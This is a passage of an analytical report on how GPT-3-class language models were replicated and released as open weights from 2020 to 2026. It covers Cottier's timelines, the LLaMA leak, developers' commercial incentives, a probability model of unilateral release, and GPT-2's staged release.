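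Cottier was 85% confident that no university, volunteer group or very small company had built a publicly known equivalent of GPT-3 by itself in the two years after its publication. EleutherAI had these outsiders in mind when it argued that just about anyone could build such a model. They had the text, and some of them may have had the skill, but they could not get enough chips unless a company or a government gave them some.

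## How GPT-3 equivalents appeared and became downloadable, 2020 to 2023

None of the nine GPT-3-like models that Cottier counted before May 2022 was publicly available. Between May and August 2022, four developers released models with at least 100 billion parameters, and two of the four let anyone download theirs. The table lists the main models in the order they became publicly known, and also includes three smaller models from EleutherAI.

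| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters | Who supplied or paid for the computing | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 2.7 billion | Google, through a research programme | Anyone |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and partners | 207 billion | Huawei | Nobody outside at launch |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | Naver | Nobody outside |
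| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Google, through a research programme | Anyone |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | AI21 Labs | Nobody outside (API only) |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Google | Nobody outside |
| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | CoreWeave | Anyone |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Google | Nobody outside |
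| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | Meta | Researchers, on request |
| June 2022 | YaLM-100B | Yandex | 100 billion | Yandex | Anyone |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | French state | Anyone, with limits on use |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | Zhipu AI | Applicants |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 65 billion | Meta | Researchers, on request; anyone after a leak in March |
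| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 70 billion | Meta | Almost anyone who accepted the licence |
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion | The institute, on Amazon's cloud | Anyone who accepted the licence |

The table leaves out several private models from late 2021, including Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters, from Microsoft and NVIDIA), Yuan 1.0 (245 billion, from the Chinese server maker Inspur) and ERNIE 3.0 Titan (260 billion, from Baidu). From 2023, parameter count is a poor guide to quality because the LLaMA models are small for their ability.

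### Three clocks

How long it took to match GPT-3 depends on which event counts as matching it. The earliest candidate is another developer privately having a better model. DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, had one within seven months. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) dates this model, Gopher, to December 2020. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, but had 280 billion parameters, so its training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, 60% more than GPT-3's. It scored 60.0% on MMLU, against GPT-3's 43.9%, and 71.6% on a high-school reading exam on which GPT-3 got 46.8%. At high-school mathematics it did slightly worse than guessing. The paper's description of the model lists DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and includes the sentence "We will not make this model available publicly."

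DeepMind's response to GPT-3 was slower than the seven-month figure suggests, because DeepMind had a head start of several months. Geoffrey Irving, the last author listed on the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, though he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google, with at least as many computers, took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

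Outsiders learned of Gopher only in December 2021, a year after DeepMind had trained it. In September 2021, 73 forecasters competing for prizes predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score of any model would be 57.1% by June 2022. Gopher, trained nine months before that forecast, eventually scored 60.0%.

The next interval is the time until another developer announced a comparable model. The South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021, 12 months after GPT-3. Cottier is only 50% confident that it was as capable as GPT-3, partly because estimates of its training compute range from 5 × 10^22 to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Four months later, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described in detail a smaller version with 82 billion parameters. Naver eventually trained that version on 300 billion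 tokens. By the 6ND formula, this took 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of GPT-3's total but above Cottier's threshold.

HyperCLOVA also suggests that web text was not equally available to everyone. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text, so Naver had to assemble its own collection of 562 billion tokens. About half was blog posts, and Naver drew on content that users had written on its own services. A competitor without a national search portal like Naver's would have found it harder to collect this much text.

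PanGu-α came a month before HyperCLOVA, and its place in the sequence is uncertain. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, trained this Chinese-language model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then moved half of the chips to other experiments partway through. They called the model under-trained because its loss was still falling at the end. Cottier took his figure of about 40 billion training tokens from a chart in the paper. The paper's own list of settings implies a much longer run, with 130,000 steps of 2,048 text sequences and another 130,000 of 1,024, at 1,024 tokens per sequence:

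130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

If that is right, PanGu-α used more compute than GPT-3, and the second interval is 11 months. The list may instead describe a planned schedule that the team did not complete. The test results don't show which is true, because Zeng and colleagues benchmarked only the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. They were still deciding whether to release the weights or offer an API.

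August 2021, 15 months in, is probably the firmest date for the second clock. AI21 Labs opened an API for its English model Jurassic-1 Jumbo that month, so outsiders could test it, and Rae and colleagues describe it as generally better than GPT-3 at predicting text.

Outsiders could first get the weights of a GPT-3 equivalent 23 months after GPT-3, when Meta released OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues let anyone download the smaller versions, with up to 66 billion parameters, but required people to apply for the full model. Meta accepted academics, staff of government and civil-society organisations, and researchers in industrial laboratories. Rethink Priorities estimates that this let hundreds to thousands of machine-learning researchers obtain the full model. Meta also published its training code and the logbook in which its engineers had recorded what went wrong.

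The first model of comparable size that anyone could download was probably YaLM-100B, which the Russian internet company Yandex published in late June 2022, almost 25 months after GPT-3. Cottier's list of 13 GPT-3-like models omits YaLM-100B, although it appears to meet his definition. Yandex trained it on 800 A100 chips for 65 days. Even at a tenth of their rated speed, those chips would have performed 1.4 × 10^23 operations. BLOOM followed in mid-July.

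EleutherAI's estimate that OpenAI had a six-month lead applied to replications, and Gopher was not a replication of GPT-3. The first successful replication, OPT-175B, took nearly four times as long.

### EleutherAI runs out of chips

EleutherAI's volunteers set out to build and release a GPT-3-class model, which the inevitability claim implies anyone with enough data and computing power could do. EleutherAI (2021) recalls that the plan began half as a joke on a chat server belonging to the programmer Shawn Presser, and the founders did not expect to get very far. Connor Leahy already had free use of TPUs, Google's AI chips, through a Google programme for researchers. Using them for a model of this size required an obscure, poorly documented code library, which slowed the volunteers down.

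A better offer arrived in January 2021, just after EleutherAI published the Pile. CoreWeave promised the group enough NVIDIA chips to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands. Stella Biderman told the other volunteers that CoreWeave liked open-source code and the prospect of "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". EleutherAI had already intended to publish the weights, but the deal now required it to.

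The group told VentureBeat that it expected its model to perform similarly to GPT-3 at roughly the same size. The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* reported that Leahy thought the model could be ready as early as August.

In the meantime, EleutherAI published two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on 21 March 2021. It had trained them as practice runs and left them on its hard drives for months, and it was surprised that anyone cared about them. In June, thirteen months after the GPT-3 paper, it released GPT-J, which had 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter member of the GPT-3 family. Volunteers could now match OpenAI's results for a model about a thirtieth the size of the full GPT-3.

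By July 2021 the volunteers had code that could handle 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide chip shortage left them without machines to run it on. When CoreWeave's cluster was ready later that year, they spent two weeks getting its unfamiliar networking equipment to work. They then started training a 20-billion-parameter model, but the run crashed more than once because they kept forgetting to move saved copies of the weights off a disk that was filling up.

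EleutherAI finished training GPT-NeoX-20B in late January 2022. EleutherAI (2022) announced the model a week before publishing the weights, to thank the donors of the chips, and CoreWeave's hosted service offered it during that week. On 9 February anyone could download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Chip supply was one reason the project stopped at that size, and some of those involved also had doubts about going further.

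Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) say in *EleutherAI* that GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest public English model of its type when it came out. They exclude an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM because much smaller models outperformed it.

EleutherAI then struggled to keep its volunteers. Leahy left to found Conjecture, and Leo Gao and Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J, joined OpenAI. EleutherAI blames the difficulty of asking people to work for free after teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Even with unlimited chips, a group like this might not have stayed together for a second large project.

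### BLOOM and the summer of 2022

BLOOM came from BigScience, a research workshop that the company Hugging Face started and about a thousand researchers joined. Two French state bodies, the computing agency GENCI and the research organisation CNRS, gave BigScience the computing power that EleutherAI lacked by granting it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Cottier values the grant at $3.4 million. BigScience trained the model on 384 A100 chips from March to July 2022, and it covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it, under a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses.

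The French government lent a supercomputer for BLOOM, and Hugging Face, which had raised about $40 million the year before, lent engineers. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who seems to have been the lead engineer, told Cottier that a few dozen people had worked on the model's design but probably only three on the engineering. BLOOM depended on both the government and the company, and either could have declined to help.

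GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had similar backing. The startup Zhipu AI agreed in late April 2022 to provide 96 servers with eight A100s each, and training began on 6 May. Accounts differ on whether anyone could download the weights. Tsinghua's announcement in August described them as publicly available, but in October Cottier found an application form much like Meta's. His summary for Rethink Priorities describes the model in one place as available to anyone and in another as requiring approval.

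The timing of the four releases is some of the best evidence for inevitability. Yandex, BigScience and Tsinghua had all secured their computers before Meta published OPT-175B in early May, so none of their models was a reaction to it. If Meta had kept OPT-175B private, anyone could still have downloaded YaLM-100B seven weeks later and BLOOM about three weeks after that. If any one of the four developers had withheld its model, the difference would have been weeks or months.

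The four groups were not entirely independent, however. They all trained on the same type of NVIDIA chip, which had gone on sale in 2020, and could read the same papers on splitting a model across thousands of chips. That may be why their four releases came within about three months of each other, after nearly two years without any. All four groups could have been slowed if those chips had been restricted or if NVIDIA had kept its software private.

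### How good the copies were

OPT-175B was the closest copy of GPT-3, and Cottier's analysis for Rethink Priorities counts it as equal, though only just. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, and 2% was the largest difference Cottier would accept. He calls this limit somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta had described its model as comparable to GPT-3, so his verdict is not fully independent of Meta's.

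The average also hides measurement problems. Zhang and colleagues left out two tests because they seemed to favour one model or the other for no good reason. They could not reproduce OpenAI's published score on one of these, a reading test called MultiRC, even when they ran GPT-3 itself through the API.

The two models also differed in ways that an average score does not capture. When given no examples, OPT-175B was better at recognising racist and sexist statements, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.667 against GPT-3's 0.628. It also preferred the stereotyped version of a sentence slightly more often, 69.5% of the time against 67.2%. Meta's researchers suspected that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in OPT-175B's training text explained both results.

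Developers' own test results are hard to compare because small changes in procedure can change scores substantially. When EleutherAI graded MMLU by the wording of the chosen answer instead of its letter, scores rose by about as much as they do when model size increases from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI also found that a bug had lowered some of the results it first published for GPT-NeoX-20B.

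Researchers at Stanford University avoided some of these problems with HELM, a project that put dozens of models through the same tests in the same way. On its shortened version of MMLU, which covers five subjects, the original GPT-3 scored about 42%. The downloadable models did much worse:

| Model | HELM score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 42% |
| GLM-130B | 34% |
| OPT-175B | 32% |
| BLOOM | 30% |
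| GPT-NeoX-20B | 28% |
| YaLM-100B | 24% |

YaLM-100B did no better than guessing, though the comparison is partly unfair because about three quarters of its training text was Russian. BLOOM was also trained on many languages that HELM barely tests. The copies compare better with GPT-3 across all of HELM's main tasks, with OPT-175B slightly ahead of it and BLOOM slightly behind. Scores also depend heavily on the testing procedure. GLM-130B's developers reported an MMLU score about one percentage point above GPT-3's, while its score in HELM was eight points below.

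By the autumn of 2022, nobody outside the large companies had a model that matched GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Outsiders did have models of GPT-3's size that matched it on many simpler tasks. These were nearly as good as GPT-3 for generating large amounts of passable text, but noticeably worse for anyone who needed correct answers.

### The first better model

On 15 November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that no model whose weights anyone could download immediately was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The word "uncontroversially" matters because a month earlier Google had published Flan-T5, whose largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored about 55% on MMLU. But Google had trained it on a huge collection of question-and-answer exercises, and it was much less useful than GPT-3 for writing at length.

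Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The largest version scored 63.4% on MMLU, well above GPT-3 and slightly above Gopher. As with OPT-175B, Meta offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a copy of the weights on BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. This meant there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Another user then proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth.

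Meta kept its application process going and sent takedown notices to people who were making the files easier to download, including Presser, on whose chat server the EleutherAI project had begun. Copies remained easy to find despite the notices.

Meta in practice lost control of LLaMA's weights when it chose to share them with many researchers it didn't know, because one leak was then enough to make them available to everyone. The release is therefore hard to classify as either deliberate or accidental.

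The leak mattered more because the models were small. OPT-175B's 350 gigabytes of weights need at least five 80-gigabyte chips. LLaMA-13B, which beats GPT-3 on most shared tests, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on one. Programmers soon found they could round each weight to four bits, which shrinks LLaMA-13B to about 6.5 gigabytes. Within about a week of the leak, hobbyists were running LLaMA models on laptops.

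In 2022, running a GPT-3-like model still took specialist skill. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and resources to do it on their own. One copy of BLOOM cost about $240 a day to run and produced 150 million English words in that time, which would have cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. After the leak, running such a model took roughly as much skill as installing a program from the internet.

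Anyone who wanted to stay within the law had to wait until the end of May 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B under the Apache licence. It scored about 51% on HELM's version of MMLU, nine points above GPT-3. The institute had started training it in December 2022, before Meta announced LLaMA, so a better model than GPT-3 would probably have become public by that summer even if LLaMA had never leaked.

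Llama 2 followed in July, with a licence that allowed commercial use except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The institute's Falcon-180B came out in September. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times the compute used for GPT-3. From then on, the public could download a model that surpassed GPT-3 in parameters, compute and test scores.

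### Who succeeded, and whether it was quick

Up to the middle of 2022, every known model on GPT-3's scale came from a well-funded company that did machine-learning research, or from a partnership with one. BigScience partnered with Hugging Face, and Tsinghua with Zhipu AI. Governments lent computers to several projects, as the Peng Cheng Laboratory did for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Cottier knew of no state laboratory that had built such a model alone, though he could not rule out secret projects. Abu Dhabi's institute came close to being the first to do so a year later, but it rented its chips from Amazon.

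Naver, AI21 Labs, DeepMind and Google all had comparable or better models before Meta did, and none of them published the weights. The ability to build such a model therefore predicts very little about whether a developer will release it, at least over two years. Some other factor distinguished Meta, Yandex, BigScience and Tsinghua, which did release theirs.

Downloadable GPT-3-style models grew slowly at first and then very quickly. For almost two years, the largest one an ordinary person could download had at most about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model in the world in February 2022, but by the end of that year, according to EleutherAI, it was tied with two others for sixth.

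Companies were also developing better models. Google described PaLM, which was clearly better than GPT-3, a month before OPT-175B appeared, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 eleven days after the LLaMA leak. Two years is a long time in a field that moved this fast. DeepMind caught up quickly, and events also moved quickly from the summer of 2022 onwards. But it is misleading to say that the public could quickly download GPT-3's equal, because a rough copy took about two years and something clearly better took almost three.

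## Why some developers publish weights and others keep them

AI21 Labs and NVIDIA both had the data and computing power to train large language models before 2022, but they kept the models' weights private for different commercial reasons. AI21 Labs sells access to its models, so publishing Jurassic-1 Jumbo would have meant giving its product away. NVIDIA sells chips, so it published its Megatron-LM code but not the weights of the model it had trained with that code, because releasing them would have saved some customers from having to train their own.

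### What a developer gains by publishing

A company that rents out computers has the simplest reason to publish weights, because customers who get a model for free may still pay the company to run it. Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026, saying that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them with their own data. Amazon also sells Ergo through its cloud service, Bedrock. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that a faster version on Amazon's own Trainium chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. CoreWeave had a similar commercial interest when it made its deal with EleutherAI.

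Publishing weights also attracts attention, which young companies can use to raise investment and hire staff. Chinese startups learned this from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose open-weight reasoning model surprised the industry in January 2025. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, companies elsewhere can run the models for users.

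Recruiting explains why developers publish their methods better than it explains why they publish weights. A researcher can earn a reputation from a detailed paper while the employer keeps the weights private. Cottier found that the developers of GPT-3-like models almost always disclosed their algorithms and settings, and he suspects that good researchers prefer to work where others can check and admire their results. But five of the nine models he studied came without training code, and only GPT-NeoX-20B came with its complete training data.

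A popular open model also brings its developer free research. Meta said in 2024 that people had downloaded its Llama models nearly 350 million times (cited in Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that researchers in the United States and China experimented on Llama while it was the best open model, and says their findings influenced later models. Alibaba's Qwen has since become the usual choice for such research.

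Some companies gain from publishing weights because it makes a rival's product worth less. Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. A company that earns its money elsewhere can afford to push prices down, while OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily do the same. In an early example, CoreWeave hoped to break what it saw as Microsoft's monopoly.

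Governments have their own reasons to support open models. France lent a supercomputer for BLOOM, and Abu Dhabi paid for Falcon. Xi Jinping, China's leader, called in July 2026 for countries to "encourage open source and openness", and Webster notes that products around the world now use Chinese models, which may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. American companies have begun to make a similar argument for the United States. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States.

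### What it gives up

Publishing weights most obviously costs a developer revenue, since anyone who has them can sell the same model for less. The faster a model goes out of date, the less revenue secrecy protects. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, to measure each version's share of the marketplace's revenue, starting four weeks after its first sales. The median frontier version lost half its share within 12 weeks and kept about 4% of it after a year. Newer models from rival firms took about four fifths of the lost share, and keeping weights secret does not prevent that kind of loss.

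A year-old model still has some value to its owner. Total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the median frontier version that was still on sale after a year earned roughly as much as before. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing one line of code, which makes them less loyal than large companies with contracts. The results suggest that publishing an old model weakens a developer's competitive position, but much less than publishing its newest one would.

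Fear of misuse is hard to tell apart from commercial interest, because a more capable model is both more dangerous and more valuable. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1, released those of GPT-2 in stages and withheld those of GPT-3. It gave misuse as a reason, but some observers pointed out that it became secretive just as its models became worth selling. The staged release of GPT-2 favours OpenAI's account, since the company had no API to protect in 2019. However, OpenAI and much of the industry later stopped describing how they trained their models, which protects a lead over competitors much more than it hinders spammers.

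Google's hesitation in 2022 looks more like real worry. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research software engineer, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" for not releasing the language model LaMDA. Turc admitted this could sound like public relations, but said Google was reluctant to put such models even into its own products. A company that cared only about revenue would presumably have used them.

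Regulation has encouraged both publishing weights and keeping them private. The Biden administration asked AI companies to secure their models' weights. The European Union's AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. European law thus gives developers an incentive to publish models as weak as GPT-3, but not their best ones.

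### Publishing because others would not

Several groups that released GPT-3 equivalents cited other developers' secrecy as their reason. Meta's paper on OPT-175B said that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to study how large language models work, which held back progress on problems such as bias and toxicity. BigScience wrote that only a few industrial laboratories had full rights to use such models, and that it was releasing BLOOM "to change this status quo". EleutherAI wanted an open copy of GPT-3, and also wanted safety researchers to have a large model to study.

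Organisations do not always give their real reasons, but Meta's decision to give the full OPT-175B only to researchers matched its stated reasons. A company mainly interested in gaining users or undercutting OpenAI's prices would have given it to businesses too.

If these groups meant what they said, withholding GPT-3 helped to create the motive for releasing its equivalents. Had OpenAI published the weights in 2020, EleutherAI would have had nothing to replicate, and Meta would have had much less reason to build its own version. The public would also have had GPT-3 two years earlier, so withholding it still delayed open access. But a developer that wants to keep its model private has to consider who might respond by building and releasing an equivalent. Giving outside researchers more access to GPT-3, perhaps including the weights under contract, might have removed Meta's stated reason for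 building OPT-175B, though it would not have satisfied EleutherAI.

When Leahy called the trend inevitable in early 2021, EleutherAI was one of very few groups trying to publish such a model. His claim is weaker evidence of inevitability because EleutherAI was itself responsible for some of the trend.

In 2022 Cottier expected this reaction against secrecy to continue for at least five years. He thought it would more likely than not fade after that, either because nobody could keep up with the leading laboratories or because those who did would decide that publishing was too risky.

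### One willing developer is enough

A single developer can make a GPT-3-class model public even if ten others keep their weights, and nobody can recall the file after thousands of people have copied it. If n developers decide independently and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9^n. That is 41% for five developers, 75% for 13 (the number of GPT-3-like models on Cottier's list) and 96% for 30. To reduce the chance to 10% with 30 developers, each would need to have at most about a 0.35% chance of publishing.

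The 10% figure is only an illustration, but it fits the early record fairly well. Before OPT-175B, nine developers in a row declined to publish their weights. That would happen 39% of the time if each developer had a 10% chance of publishing, and 4% of the time if each had a 30% chance.

Developers also vary widely around the average. AI21 Labs was never likely to publish Jurassic-1 Jumbo, while BigScience existed to publish BLOOM. When one group is nearly certain to release its model, the reluctance of all the others makes almost no difference to whether an open model appears, which then depends on whether that group can get enough chips.

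The calculation changes a great deal when something binds all the developers at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a law, or a condition imposed by the only chip supplier, stops every release. If it does not, each developer has a 20% chance of publishing. The average developer still publishes 10% of the time, but the chance of at least one release is now

½ × (1 − 0.8^n)

which can never exceed 50%, however many developers there are.

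| Capable developers | Independent decisions | One shared constraint, 50% likely | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 13 | 75% | 47% | 10% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 10% |

The constraint has to bind every developer, though. If the 30 developers are split evenly between two countries whose governments decide separately, each with a 50% chance of forbidding release, the chance of at least one release rises from 50% to 73%. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues similarly that bans on open models cannot work. Training a model somewhat behind the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, so if the United States banned open models above some size, another country would eventually publish one. This argument is convincing for rules made by a single country, but less so for a restriction on chips,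 because developers in many countries buy their chips from the same few companies.

### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people all want what is best for their group, and any one of them can alone take an action that affects everyone. Each person has to estimate whether the action would help, and the estimates contain errors, so the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefit.

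Suppose publishing a model would do one unit of harm, and developers' estimates of its value follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly think the release beneficial 16% of the time. With five developers making independent errors, at least one would think so 58% of the time. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by acting only if most of the others would agree.

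The unilateralist's curse is a useful analogy for open weights, but it applies to people who share a goal and disagree about the facts. Amazon and AI21 Labs could agree about the effects of publishing a model and still choose differently, because Amazon rents out computers and AI21 Labs sells access to models. Changing what they earn from publishing might therefore change their decisions, but comparing their estimates of its effects would not.

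Under the philosophers' remedy, other people's restraint also counts as a warning, because it suggests that they have seen something wrong with the action. EleutherAI and BigScience instead took OpenAI's and Google's restraint as a reason to publish. This was not necessarily careless, because a company's decision to hold back to protect its revenue is no evidence that release would be harmful. Restraint can work as a warning only if outsiders can tell which refusals were about safety.

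The unilateralist's curse is a problem only if the action is a mistake, and whether publishing GPT-3-class weights did more harm than good is a separate question.

### Release policies in late 2026

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two language models called gpt-oss. It launched GPT-5 the same month but kept its weights private. Google was already doing something similar, selling Gemini while publishing the weights of a smaller family called Gemma.

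Meta has arrived at much the same policy after changing course twice. It published its Llama models, then kept the first versions of their successor, Muse Spark, private. In September 2026 it declined to say whether it would publish the weights of the newest version, Muse Spark 1.3. On 15 October Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced weights that anyone could download, and said the company wanted everyone to have access to the best models. But Meta had launched a stronger system, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier and kept it private. Wang said that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

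Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks that Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta says it added the training because open weights carry their own risks. Under the licence, a company with revenue of more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its products, and everyone must accept a list of forbidden uses. These terms also cover the text the model produces. Other prominent open-weight developers set similar revenue limits, which let them claim a share when cloud companies resell their models. Developers can now publish weights and still collect some of the income, which makes the decision easier than it was for AI21 Labs in 2021. This depends on people obeying the licence, and Lambert expects many to ignore it.

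Moonshot, the Chinese startup that makes Kimi, publishes the weights of its best models. When it began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it promised on the Kimi website to release the full weights by 4 November, and it did. During the twelve days in between, the model was available only from Moonshot.

Alibaba did not publish the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, when it launched the model in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that customers can use it only through Alibaba's own apps and its API, at $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. However, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that the previous version, Qwen3.8-Max, was the first in the Max series to have its weights published, in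 August 2026, so Alibaba was returning to its usual practice for the series after one exception. It still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba all sell their strongest models and publish the weights of weaker ones. Releasing the weaker models wins them users and goodwill without giving away their main product. This policy is enough for anyone who only wants a model as good as GPT-3, because the models these companies consider safe and commercially harmless to release surpassed GPT-3 long ago.

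### How secure the supply is

People who want open weights close to the frontier depend on far fewer developers. In February 2026, Lambert observed that all the open models people had discussed over the previous year came from China, and that before then they had almost always been Meta's. In October, Lambert calculated that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (from the American startup Reflection), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

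Twenty models from several competing companies would be a secure supply if the companies decided independently, but they all answer to one government. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers from the continuing releases that officials have not yet found the risk unacceptable. He warns against reading too much into Xi's praise of openness, because Xi asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech. In July, *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models, including open ones, with Alibaba and other companies. Alibaba might have kept Qwen4-Max private because of those talks, or it might equally have wanted the revenue.

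A lack of money could also reduce the supply of open models. The mid-2026 essay in Interconnects argues that this supply depends entirely on economics, however many people want the models. It predicted that Chinese developers would have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their models would begin to fall behind three to nine months later. Moonshot is more vulnerable to funding trouble than Amazon or Alibaba, which can fund models from their other businesses. But large companies can also lose interest in open models, as Meta did for a time.

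The supply of open models became more varied in the last quarter of 2026. Meta and Amazon published large models within seven weeks of each other, and the French company Mistral announced one. The three companies have different incentives and no single government controls them all, so they are less likely to stop publishing at the same time. Their models would not yet fully replace the Chinese ones. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks. If Beijing had forbidden open releases in December 2026, the best newly published models would have been somewhat weaker, but anyone could still have used the Kimi weights released in November.

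GPT-3-class weights would remain available even if all of these companies stopped publishing them, because thousands of people already have copies and training a replacement is now cheap.

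## How much delay withholding has bought, from GPT-2 to Gopher

OpenAI first tried to slow the spread of a language model in 2019, with GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2. Outsiders could afford to copy GPT-2, and several did within months, so the episode shows fairly directly how much time a developer gains by keeping weights private. Estimating that delay for GPT-3 and its successors takes much more guesswork.

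### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company called its approach an experiment and said it was not sure this was the right decision. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it themselves, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time for discussion.

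In May 2019 OpenAI released the next larger version of GPT-2 and called its policy staged release. Before it released the largest version, others had released a comparable model.

| 2019 | Model that anyone could now download | Parameters | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | OpenAI |
| May | GPT-2, second version | 355 million | OpenAI |
| August | GPT-2, third version | 774 million | OpenAI |
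| August | OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Two students at Brown University |
| September | CTRL | 1.6 billion | Salesforce |
| September | Grover, largest version | Similar to the full GPT-2 | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI |
| November | GPT-2, full version | 1.5 billion | OpenAI |

OpenAI held the full GPT-2 model back for almost nine months, but the public had a rough equivalent after six. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. It estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious user by about four to seven months, and calls the release a partial success.

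OpenAI did at least keep the weights of GPT-2's larger versions secret for as long as it wanted, even though it shared them with four outside research groups. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### What OpenAI did with the time

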